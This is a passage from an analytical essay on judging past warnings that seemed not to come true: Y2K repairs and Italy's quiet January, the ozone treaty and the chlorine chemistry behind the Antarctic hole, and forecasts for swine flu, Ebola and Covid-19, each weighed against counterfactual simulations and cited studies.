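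In Russia and Ukraine, fossil-fuel power stations did have Y2K faults in their automatic controls, and staff ran the stations by hand. Luck may also have helped. According to one report at Umpleby's conference, electricity consumption on New Year's Eve was a third of the normal level, so other plants could easily make up the loss when some power equipment failed.

Quiggin anticipated most of this. He replied that very poor countries might have had fewer computers to go wrong, but that this explanation was absurd for Italy. The standard account also implied that countries with the oldest machines should have suffered most. He disputed the suggestion that late starters had borrowed the work of others, because the official story had been that people must check vast numbers of individual devices, and nobody can borrow a check on a particular device in a particular building. He added that if borrowing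 worked so well, Australia should perhaps have followed Italy's example.

His first answer works against the warning as people usually stated it. It is weaker if engineers can identify the few faulty models, because an Italian waterworks can then look up its controller in an American waterworks' list. Lists and patches would not have repaired programs that an Italian bank had written for itself, but the cheap tools could have helped. His second answer is about whether early repairs were worth the money, not whether the danger was real. Somebody had to go first and pay for the tools, and a country that waited was gambling that others would finish in time, though Australia might still have done better to wait.

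### How far borrowed repairs weaken the test

Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that Y2K would severely disrupt an unprepared country. Suppose also that Italy had a 10% chance of avoiding severe disruption if that belief is right and nobody repaired its systems, and a 95% chance if the belief is wrong. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much the conclusion depends on whether Italy benefited from repairs made elsewhere.

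If no repairs reached Italy from outside, its quiet January lowers the probability that the warning was right from 50% to about 10%. If outside repairs had removed nearly all the danger, Italy would have had a 95% chance of staying quiet even if the warning was right. Given a 50% chance that repairs had done this, the probability that the warning was right falls only to 36%, and given a 90% chance, only to 48%.

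Eastern Europe and small firms were quiet too, and the same figures can be used for each. If a single explanation, such as shared patches, covers both of these and Italy, and has an even chance of being true, the warning ends up with a probability of 33%. If each case needs its own explanation, and each explanation has an independent, even chance of being true, the probability is 14%. The warning's defenders offered different explanations for different places: multinationals for Italy, manual operation for Russia and Ukraine, and quick unreported repairs for small firms. Lakatos would have called this ad hoc in his third sense, since each explanation may be true but the original warning had not led anyone to look for it. Shared patches and tools are the best candidate for a common cause, because the theory of the fault implies that a correction that works in one copy of a program will work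 in every other copy.

The story about multinationals also explains too little. It could account for the power staying on in Italy, but Gartner's prediction concerned a third of all organisations, and Shell and its peers had no reason to repair a small-town council's computers. The Senate committee listed the Italian faults it had heard of, though it could not verify them: some 20 small-town governments reported miscellaneous problems, courts in Naples and Venice had failures, the central court in Bari lost its data for 1999, and Telecom Italia had billing errors. It looks as if many Italian systems had gone unrepaired and the consequences were mostly a nuisance.

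The same list contains a rough comparison between countries that prepared to different degrees. Surveys found computer failures at about 5% of private firms in the UK and malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France, where Gartner thought preparations were worse. Gartner correctly predicted that France would have more failures, but it had forecast critical failures at 15% of British organisations and 33% of French ones. The survey figures are lower even though they seem to include faults of any size. The surveys may have asked different questions, and small firms differ from large ones, so this is weak evidence that preparation made some difference and that Gartner greatly overestimated the damage.

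Under-reporting cannot explain the gap between Gartner's forecast and the recorded failures. The committee noted that 32 countries reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many there. But while a company can hide a small fault such as a wrong date on an invoice, it cannot easily hide a three-day shutdown from its customers, and a third of all companies certainly could not have done so at once.

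The warning about the unprepared was therefore largely wrong about the size of the harm. Outside help makes it impossible to say how far off it was, particularly for power and water. For ordinary offices and small businesses, the simplest explanation is that most faults were minor and people fixed them as they appeared.

### Needed repairs and wasted money

The Senate committee concluded that the effort was justified and the spending necessary, while Quiggin concluded that most of the money was wasted. The repairs could have been needed even if most of the money was wasted, so these verdicts may not contradict each other.

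A hypothetical company has 100 old systems, each of which would cost $1 million to repair. Five would fail disastrously if left alone, at a cost of $30 million each. The other 95 have small faults that staff could fix for $200,000 each when they appear. Repairing all 100 in advance would cost $100 million and prevent $169 million of losses, so it is better than doing nothing. But repairing only the five dangerous systems in advance and fixing the rest when they fail would cost $24 million, so repairing everything would waste $76 million.

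That assumes the company knew which five systems were dangerous. If it had to inspect all 100 to find out, at $300,000 each, the cheaper plan would cost $54 million and the waste would be $46 million. Kraft, likewise, could not tell which three of its controllers had faults until it had tested the others. Testing a controller that turns out to be sound is no more a mistake than covering raisins on a day when it doesn't rain. Replacing a controller without testing it is much harder to defend, and so is checking office microwaves for the bug, as some organisations did.

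The committee defended the spending based on what it had known in 1998 and early 1999, which is the right standard for judging a decision. But it compared the full effort only with inaction and an unspecified "lesser effort", and never estimated the cost of repairing only critical systems. It was also judging an effort it had spent two years urging people to make.

Quiggin uses the same standard and says that the evidence available early in 1999 should have been enough to justify fixing on failure, and that it was decisive by the middle of the year. Thomas reports that IDC put American spending in 1999 at $34 billion, and the same firm estimated the American total at $134 billion. If the two figures are comparable, about three-quarters of the American money was spent before the quiet months of 1999 could provide that evidence. To show that most of this spending was a mistake at the time,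 Quiggin has to rely on his more general arguments about backups, leap years and batteries, which were available earlier but were weaker, as the smelter and PathLAN show.

A proper evaluation would compare similar organisations that spent different amounts, and count silent errors as well as crashes. Quiggin wrote in 2004 that nobody had made a serious evaluation, and he still complained of the lack of one in his retrospective. The Australian government estimated that the national effort cost A$12 billion, but published only a 17-page report that did not attempt to weigh the benefits against the costs.

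## Scoring the ozone warnings

Critics of the Y2K warnings could point to Italy, which prepared comparatively little and had few problems. No country can serve as a similar comparison for the ozone warnings, because winds spread ozone-damaging gases around the whole planet, whichever country releases them. The ozone warnings still have better evidence behind them, because the response took years to work and scientists could observe the early damage in the meantime.

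### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 km up, where it absorbs ultraviolet (UV) light that would otherwise cause sunburn and skin cancer. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974) that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy some of it. The mechanism has four steps:

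1. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground and do not wash out in rain, so they stay in the air for decades.
2. They drift up to the stratosphere, where strong UV light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom emerges from the fourth step unchanged and goes back to the third. It can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it from the cycle.

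Predicting how much ozone the world would lose was much harder. The US National Academy of Sciences made four estimates of the eventual loss if CFC emissions continued at about their current rate.

| Report | Eventual loss of ozone | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7%, with a range of 2–20% | Chemists had just realised that some chlorine gets locked up in chlorine nitrate |
| 1979 | About 16.5% | A reaction that indirectly frees chlorine proved much faster than they had thought |
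| 1982 | 5–9% | New measurements implied fewer of the molecules that free chlorine |
| 1984 | 2–4% | Further corrections to reaction rates |

By 1984 a reader of these reports could reasonably have thought the danger was fading. The mechanism had not changed, but the estimates of ozone loss depended on the speeds of more than a hundred reactions, which chemists kept remeasuring. To the Academy's credit, its first range was wide enough to include all its later estimates, but that range allowed only for errors in the known chemistry.

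The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. The theory could still be tested, because CFCs last so long that chlorine kept building up in the stratosphere throughout the 1980s.

### The hole that the models missed

The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone above its Halley station since the 1950s. In *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (1985), Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported that the October average had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200, mostly since the mid-1970s. A hundred Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level, so a three-millimetre layer had thinned by about a third.

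This loss counts as a failure of the models, even though they had predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone and had erred by predicting too little harm. They had predicted a loss of a few per cent over many decades, with the strongest effect about 40 km up. The actual loss was far larger and faster, came only in spring, and was mostly below 25 km. The known mechanism could not have caused it, because the fourth step needs loose oxygen atoms, which are scarce at that height under the low spring sun.

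Researchers soon had three kinds of explanation. One was that ozone-poor air was rising from lower altitudes over Antarctica. Another was that a peak in solar activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. The third still attributed the loss to chlorine, but through chemistry that the models had left out. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues proposed a version of it in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (1986).

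Most stratospheric chlorine is normally stored in two fairly harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air that becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form. On the surface of the cloud particles the two compounds react:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃.

The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, which removes the nitrogen that would otherwise bind the chlorine again. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine molecules (Cl₂) into atoms, which attack ozone. In 1987 Luisa and Mario Molina completed the explanation with a cycle that doesn't need free oxygen atoms. Two ClO molecules join, and sunlight then breaks up the pair, releasing the chlorine.

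### What the aircraft found in 1987

The three explanations disagreed about much more than ozone, so scientists could test them by sampling the air inside the vortex.

| | Chlorine monoxide | Nitrogen oxides | Movement of the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine on cloud particles | Very high | Very low | No upward flow needed |
| Rising air | Normal | No special change | Upward |
| Solar activity | Normal | High | No upward flow needed |
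| Measured in 1987 | Very high | Very low | Downward over the winter |

In August and September 1987, NASA flew a converted spy plane from Punta Arenas in Chile into the vortex, at a height of about 18 km. Chlorine monoxide was at least a hundred times as abundant there as at the same height in mid-latitudes. In late August, chlorine monoxide was already high while most of the ozone was still there. By the flight of 16 September, much of the ozone had gone, and as the plane crossed into the vortex, chlorine monoxide rose almost exactly where ozone fell. The instruments also found little nitrous oxide, which rising air would have brought up in large amounts from near the ground.

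This was a progressive revision in Lakatos's sense. The hole itself could not count as evidence for the new chemistry, because scientists had devised that chemistry to explain it. The readings of chlorine monoxide and nitrogen oxides could, and they were what only this explanation predicted. If cold clouds were responsible, chlorine monoxide should also rise over the Arctic in a cold winter, and measurements from aircraft flying out of Norway in early 1989 showed that it did.

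Without waiting for these results, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts CFCs and similar chemicals, on 16 September 1987, the day of that flight. It committed industrial countries to halving their CFC production by the end of the century. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a ban, which took effect in 1996 for industrial countries and in 2010 for developing ones. The negotiators acted on a theory that had just failed to predict the largest ozone loss on record, but their decision was still reasonable. The mechanism was well tested, chlorine levels were rising, and nobody could rule out chlorine as the cause of the hole. CFCs released during further years of study would also have remained in the air for decades.

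### Simulating a world without the treaty

The treaty protected the ozone layer over every country, so chemists compare the real atmosphere with a simulated one in which the treaty never existed. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) used a model in which chemistry, sunlight and winds affect one another, and assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The Antarctic hole lasts all year, and another opens over the Arctic.

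In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stays level until about 2053, then collapses to almost nothing by 2058 because the air there has become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, sunburning UV in the northern mid-latitudes in summer has more than doubled, and sunlight in a city like Washington would burn skin in about five minutes.

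In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015), Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues also assumed 3% annual growth, but they stopped at 2013 and ran their model with recorded winds and temperatures. The simulated world therefore had the same weather as the real one and differed only in its chemistry. Without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013. The unusually cold Arctic winter of 2011 would have produced a deep hole there too, with less than 120 Dobson units of ozone in places. Ozone loss over the northern mid-latitudes would have more than doubled, to about 15%.

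Because the simulation uses real weather, the simulated ozone loss cannot change that weather. In reality, losing ozone cools the stratosphere, which can cause further loss. The model of Newman and colleagues includes that feedback, but *It's official*, a blog post on their paper, pointed out that the model left out the effect of the extra CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases, on sea temperatures. The model also left uncertain how more UV would affect the chemistry of the lower atmosphere.

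Young, Harper and colleagues simulated the consequences for plants in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021). In their simulation, extra UV stunts plants, so plants and soils hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century. The carbon dioxide left in the air adds 0.5 to 1°C to the warming from the CFCs themselves. The range is wide partly because the researchers tried several strengths for the effect of UV on growth, which experiments have measured only at far lower doses than the simulation reaches.

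### How much depends on the assumed growth

Growth of 3% a year is an economic assumption that can't be tested by measurement. It implies that production in 2065 would be ten times its 1987 level. It also implies that governments would do nothing while their citizens got sunburned in five minutes, which is hard to believe. Without the Montreal Protocol, governments would probably have signed a later treaty in a panic, so 67% overstates the Protocol's effect.

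The danger did not depend on growth, though. In the late 1980s the world released roughly 350,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11, one of the two main CFCs. The gas survives in the air for about 50 years on average, so about a fiftieth of it disappears each year. At constant emissions, the amount in the air goes on rising until yearly losses match yearly emissions:

350,000 × 50 = 17.5 million tonnes.

Freezing emissions would eventually have raised the concentration in the air to about three times its level at the time. Halving them, as the 1987 treaty promised for industrial countries, would still have raised it by more than half. Most of the credit the Montreal Protocol gets for saving the ozone layer therefore belongs to its amendments of 1990 and 1992.

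### Why the simulations deserve some trust

Simulations of what would have happened to the ozone layer if the warning had been ignored can't confirm the warning by themselves, because they assume the theory behind it. But chemists can test the same models by running them with the emissions that really occurred and comparing the results with measurements. *State of the Climate in 2025* (2026), for example, plots decades of measured ozone against the range of results from a group of such models.

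To pass, a model has to reproduce ozone falling while chlorine rose and stopping its fall once chlorine peaked, with the losses at the right heights and in the right months. Agreement with measurements from before 2000 is only moderately impressive, because the modellers knew those measurements when they built their models. The years since are a better test, because scientists projected a slow recovery before anyone had observed one.

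These checks cover only the amounts of chlorine that the real atmosphere has contained. Chipperfield and colleagues simulated moderately more chlorine than that, and the later decades of the other two simulations contain far more. The estimate of a 40% larger hole in 2013 therefore deserves much more confidence than the projected collapse of tropical ozone in the 2050s, and the figures for plant carbon deserve less than either.

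### Signs of recovery

If the theory is right, ozone should return slowly as chlorine declines. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole. The expected improvement in ozone is therefore still small, and WMO's *Ozone and UV Bulletin No. 3* (2025) warns that year-to-year changes in air movements can hide it.

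A single year's ozone hole can be badly misleading, as the last two seasons show. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in over two decades. At its worst it was short of 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) put its average area at 9.6 million square miles, more than twice that of the United States, and attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex.

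Weather is a testable explanation for a large hole, because extreme cold inside the vortex has been part of the theory since 1986 and meteorologists measure it separately from ozone. They also found that the vortex was strong because the large-scale waves that usually disturb it were weak in August and September. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. This is a smaller claim of credit for the warnings than the one about 2065, but it is better supported because it needs no assumption about how production would have grown.

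Defenders of the treaty have to allow for the weather in good years too, because only a trend over many years can show whether the ozone layer is recovering. TASS's *Ozone hole shrinks to its smallest in decades in 2025* (2026) reports WMO's view that the large holes of 2020 to 2023 were most likely natural fluctuations. If so, the small hole of 2025 is not strong evidence of recovery. Newman also told NOAA that the hole has been forming later in the season in recent years, a sign of healing, but WMO recorded a relatively early start in 2025.

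Solomon, Ivy and colleagues looked for such a trend in *Emergence of healing in the Antarctic ozone layer* (2016). They concentrated on September, when the hole is still growing and its size depends on how fast chlorine destroys ozone. By October, nearly all the ozone at some heights is gone, so a little less chlorine makes little difference. They found that the September hole had shrunk by more than 4 million square kilometres since 2000, though the uncertainty was nearly as large as the trend. In their model, falling chlorine and bromine accounted for about half of the shrinkage. In October 2015, however, the hole was very large, after particles from the Chilean volcano Calbuco gave the chlorine more surfaces to react on.

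A stronger test came from Wang, Solomon and colleagues in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (2025). They borrowed a method that climate scientists use to separate human influence from natural variation:

- Simulations with declining CFCs gave them the pattern of ozone change to expect at each height in each month, which is the "fingerprint".
- They measured how closely satellite observations since 2005 matched that pattern.
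- They used simulations to find out how often natural variation alone would produce as good a match.

By 2018 the match was close enough to attribute the recovery to declining CFCs with 95% confidence. A run of mild winters can raise total ozone, but it is unlikely to add ozone at just the heights and in just the months expected from the chemistry. The method's weakness is that its estimate of natural variation also comes from models. If real Antarctic weather varies more than simulated weather does, the confidence should be lower.

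### A lapse that showed up in the air

The treaty's history also includes something close to an accidental test of what happens when the response to a warning lapses. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2010, so its atmospheric concentration should have kept falling at a steady or slightly increasing rate. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012.

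The reasoning is the same as in the calculation of what a freeze would have done. If C is the amount in the air and the gas lasts 50 years, then

emissions = yearly change in C + C/50.

With no emissions at all, the concentration of CFC-11 would fall by 2% a year. It had always fallen more slowly because old insulating foam and refrigerators leak. A further slowdown means that either emissions have risen or the gas is lasting longer. Montzka and colleagues calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Old foam was unlikely to have caused such a sudden increase. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a new source in the north.

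Rigby, Park and colleagues, in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), then used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% or more of the global increase to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Campaigners had also found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the banned gas. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal production, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

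This episode is good evidence that the treaty kept emissions down, because they rose when some producers broke the rules and fell when enforcement tightened. It is not direct evidence about ozone, because the extra emissions were too small and brief to have a detectable effect on the ozone layer. The link from CFC-11 to ozone loss still rests on the chemistry. People discovered the violations only because they were sampling the air independently of what governments reported.

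This sampling still has gaps. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed a mismatch between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty also controls. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, they also discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on a decision.

### What is still uncertain

The projected date of recovery keeps changing. Under current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. WMO cites these dates from the 2022 edition of the assessment it produces every four years with the UN Environment Programme. The executive summary of the 2026 edition is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

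One reason for doubt is that the treaty still lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, argue that industrial emissions are now slowing recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay full recovery by up to a decade, towards the 2070s.

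The health benefits are much less certain than the benefits to ozone. In *Updating the Atmospheric and Health Effects Framework Model* (2020), the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty and its amendments would prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. These estimates depend on predictions of emissions without the treaty, the ozone loss that would follow, the extra UV at ground level and the cancers it would cause decades later. Only the predictions of ozone loss and UV have passed tests like those of 1987.

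Cancer registries cannot easily provide the missing test, because sunbathing habits, holidays abroad and better diagnosis also change the number of recorded cases. Even UV readings, on their own, can make the treaty look like a failure. news.at's *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie Anfang der 90er-Jahren* reports from WMO's bulletin that UV has risen by as much as 20% in parts of Europe since the mid-1990s, mainly because there are fewer clouds. Cancers in the simulated world are also hard to estimate, because people who burned within five minutes would cover up or stay indoors, and nobody knows how many cases that would have prevented.

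## Scoring pandemic warnings

The ozone layer takes decades to respond to a treaty, but an epidemic can slow within weeks of a frightening news bulletin, because people can stay at home and cut the contacts through which it spreads. Epidemiologists measure its spread by the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. Cases rise if R is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. Ten rounds of infection multiply new cases by 58 if R is 1.5, but by less than 3 if it is 1.1. A modest change in behaviour can therefore make a sound forecast look absurd, and so can a modest error in estimating R.

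### Swine flu, 1976

In early 1976 a swine flu virus infected recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. Sencer and Millar (2006) recount in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that the virus had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. David Sencer was then director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the American public health agency.

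Officials had to decide quickly, partly because manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilized eggs and had just finished the year's production. If they slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did at that point, they could not make a new vaccine for several months. According to the memo that set out the options, the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford agreed to offer the vaccine to everyone, at a budgeted cost of $137 million.

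Health workers vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn. Nobody found a case outside Fort Dix. But early figures cited in *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* suggested that Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, was about seven times as common among the vaccinated. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December.

People heeded the warning and the pandemic did not come, but vaccination cannot have been the reason. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* reports that the virus infected some 230 soldiers over three weeks and then vanished, perhaps because it ran out of susceptible recruits. That was months before the vaccination campaign began. The campaign also reached only about a fifth of Americans, so most of humanity served as an unvaccinated comparison group. The absence of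 a pandemic is therefore almost as strong evidence against the hazard as it would have been if nobody had acted on the warning.

The virologist Edwin Kilbourne warned of a possible pandemic in the *New York Times* on the day he was told about the Fort Dix virus, an episode he recalls in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. He wrote that flu pandemics come every 11 years and that the last had begun in 1968. Walter Dowdle remarks in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* that the discovery of a likely strain almost on schedule made an impression. In 2005 the same newspaper reported that 37 years had passed since the last pandemic. Ten weeks of vaccination cannot explain such a long gap, so the theory of an 11-year cycle has failed.

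Whether officials were right to be afraid in March 1976 is a separate question. Dowdle writes that a month after the outbreak there was no evidence for or against a coming pandemic, and no similar case to go by. Even a low probability of a pandemic would have justified ordering the vaccine. For example, if a pandemic would have cost $10 billion and vaccination would have prevented half the loss, the $137 million was worth spending at any probability above 2.7%.

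Starting the injections in the autumn was a separate decision, and by then officials had months of further evidence. Suppose they had put the chance of a pandemic at 10% in March. The 1918 virus had also struck an army camp in spring and caused widespread outbreaks only in late summer, so a real pandemic might have shown no sign by the autumn. Even if the chance of that was 30%, seeing no sign should have cut the 10% to about 3%. One member of the government's vaccine committee had wanted to stockpile the vaccine and wait. Kilbourne opposed this, and officials feared that flu would spread faster than they could organise a campaign. Sencer, who lost his job after the programme, still thought in 2006 that the government had chosen wisely, but he and Millar conceded that the decision to start vaccinating deserved serious debate.

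### Ebola, 2014

The CDC's warning about Ebola in West Africa was much more exact. In September 2014 Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the agency published two projections for Liberia and Sierra Leone. Without further intervention or changes in behaviour, the two countries would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after a correction for unreported ones. If health workers could get 70% of patients into treatment units or other safe settings by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January.

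The two countries eventually reported about 25,000 cases, and the whole epidemic, including Guinea, came to about 28,600. The figure to compare with these counts is 550,000, because the 1.4 million includes unreported cases. The first projection was still about 22 times the two countries' total. The second was much closer, but too optimistic about Sierra Leone, where the epidemic lasted for most of 2015.

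Part of the gap was model error, and the September figures give a rough estimate of how much. The CDC model, fitted to data up to late August, projected about 8,000 reported cases for the two countries by the end of September. The World Health Organization counted about 6,000. The warning was only a week old by then, so the response to it can't explain the difference. If the model's error kept compounding by a third every month, its projection would have been about four times too high by 20 January. A real fall in transmission would then account for the remaining factor of five or six. This estimate is crude, because late reports may have lowered the September count, but it suggests that neither model error nor the response accounts for the whole gap.

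Published estimates of R also varied enough to produce a large error. *Understanding Ebola* lists estimates of 1.36, 1.59 and 1.83 for Liberia. If a round of infection takes about two weeks, there were eight rounds between the warning and 20 January. New cases would have multiplied by 12 on the lowest estimate and by 126 on the highest.

Other researchers recorded the epidemic's slowdown as it happened. *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV) During the 2014 Outbreak* (Althaus, 2014) reported no decline in Liberia's reproduction number by the end of August. By the end of October, *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* (Shaman, Yang and Kandula, 2014) reported some evidence of slower growth there. In November, *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, 2014) reported a decline in cases in the county containing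 Monrovia, the capital. That same month, *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* (Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues, 2014) still found that different models gave different answers for Liberia.

The hazard was clearly real, since Ebola was spreading fast before the warning and went on to kill more than 11,000 people. The fall in transmission must also have prevented many cases, but the CDC's projection does not deserve much of the credit. *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* estimates that Liberia's R fell well below 1 from mid-October, only a few weeks after the projection appeared, and foreign governments could hardly have built and staffed many treatment units by then. Liberians already knew the disease was dangerous without the forecast, because they had been watching it kill people for months.

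### The scenarios in Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, a warning that became famous as Report 9. They simulated the spread of Covid-19 through the homes, schools and workplaces of Great Britain, assuming that each early case would infect 2.4 other people and that 0.9% of those infected would die. They calculated that if nobody did anything, 81% of the population would catch the virus and about 510,000 people would die. Simple multiplication gives a somewhat lower death toll, since 81% of 65 million people is about 53 million, and 0.9% of those is about 474,000.

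The forecast of 510,000 deaths assumed no control measures or spontaneous changes in behaviour, a scenario the team called "unlikely". They also gave results for several policies.

| What Britain does | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: the sick isolate, their households quarantine and the over-70s avoid contact for a few months | About 255,000 |
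| Suppression: everyone keeps their distance, the sick isolate and their households quarantine | 98,000 |
| The same, with schools and universities closed | 39,000 |

The suppression figures, reprinted in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, assume that the government imposes distancing whenever intensive-care units admit 400 Covid patients in a week, and lifts it when admissions fall. For a slightly more infectious virus, with an R of 2.6, lowering the threshold from 400 to 60 reduces projected deaths under the strictest policy from 48,000 to 12,000, because distancing starts earlier.

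The UK's death toll had reached 227,000 when the pandemic was declared over in 2023, according to BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. It is unfair to call Report 9 alarmist by comparing this toll with 510,000, or complacent by comparing it with 39,000, because Britain did not follow any of the policies in the table. It began with voluntary measures, went into lockdown a week later, reopened in summer, and locked down again in autumn and winter. A more transmissible variant then appeared, and vaccines arrived sooner than the report's team had expected.

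Even if a government had followed a scenario exactly, the death toll might have been a weak test of the model, because the projected range can be wide. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, another UK modelling study, projects 50,000 deaths under its strictest lockdown scenario, with a range from 9,300 to 160,000.

Some of Report 9's other claims are easier to check. It predicted that transmission would quickly rebound if governments relaxed their measures. This could be tested because England did relax its measures, lifting most restrictions on 4 July 2020. Cases rose again in the autumn.

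The value of R it assumed was probably too low. A later estimate for 11 European countries put the average at 3.8 before governments acted, although such estimates depend on how quickly one infection leads to the next. A higher R would have meant a faster epidemic than the team warned about.

Forecasts for Israel show how to separate a wrong model from a successful response. *The role of models as a decision-making support tool* reports that one team predicted 46,772 deaths in the first wave, and 289 people died. The lockdown might explain much of that gap. In the second wave, the forecasts of infections were about right, but two of the teams predicted two to three times too many critically ill patients. Fewer infections can't explain that error, so the models must have overestimated how often an infection became critical, at least among people infected in that wave.

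### Lives saved by subtraction

People often estimate how many lives the response saved by subtracting actual deaths from the deaths projected in an unmitigated scenario, so the answer depends almost entirely on the scenario. A UK government assessment credited mitigation with preventing up to 1.5 million deaths, compared with an "illustrative" worst case. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) started from Report 9 and arrived at about 300,000.

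Wood and colleagues, who are critics of the British response, used 300,000 as an upper bound on lives saved when they argued about its cost. At ten years of life lost per death, that is 3 million life-years. They put the cost of the measures at £1 trillion in borrowing and lost output, or about £330,000 per life-year saved. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence usually approves a drug only if it costs less than about £30,000 per life-year.

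This is a serious argument, and people who credit lockdowns with saving lives seldom answer it. But 300,000 isn't strictly an upper bound, because Report 9 left out the extra deaths expected once hospitals were overwhelmed. Government measures also don't account for all of the £1 trillion, because frightened customers would have stayed away from restaurants anyway. Wood and colleagues partly allow for this when they say that some of the damage would have occurred under any response.

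*Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) gave the most widely quoted estimate of lives saved. They used deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020 to estimate how many people had caught the virus some weeks earlier, and from that how R had changed. On average, R had fallen from about 3.8 to 0.66. They then simulated the same weeks with R kept at its starting value, and concluded that interventions had prevented 3.1 million deaths.

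Their infection estimates are the best evidence that the danger had not simply passed. They put the share of people infected in these countries by 4 May at between 3.2% and 4%, and a large antibody survey in Spain closely matched their estimate for that country. An epidemic that ends on its own, as swine flu may have done at Fort Dix, stops because few susceptible people remain, but in these countries well over 90% of people had not yet caught the virus. Some epidemiologists think that immunity among the most exposed people slows an epidemic earlier than simple models imply, which would reduce the number of deaths averted. Even so, an epidemic with an R of 3.8 would be very unlikely to stop after infecting only 4% of people.

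The figure of 3.1 million is much less secure. The 11 countries have about 375 million people, so it amounts to roughly one death for every 120 of them, about what one would expect if nearly everyone had caught the virus by early May. The simulation assumes that people keep working, commuting and visiting friends while this happens. Similarly, in the simulated world without an ozone treaty, nobody reacts to getting sunburned after five minutes outdoors. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that R would have fallen even without government action and that their model therefore overestimates the deaths. They still called the estimate plausible because it held up when they changed their assumptions about the timing of infections and deaths, but they did not test what would happen if people reacted to the epidemic.

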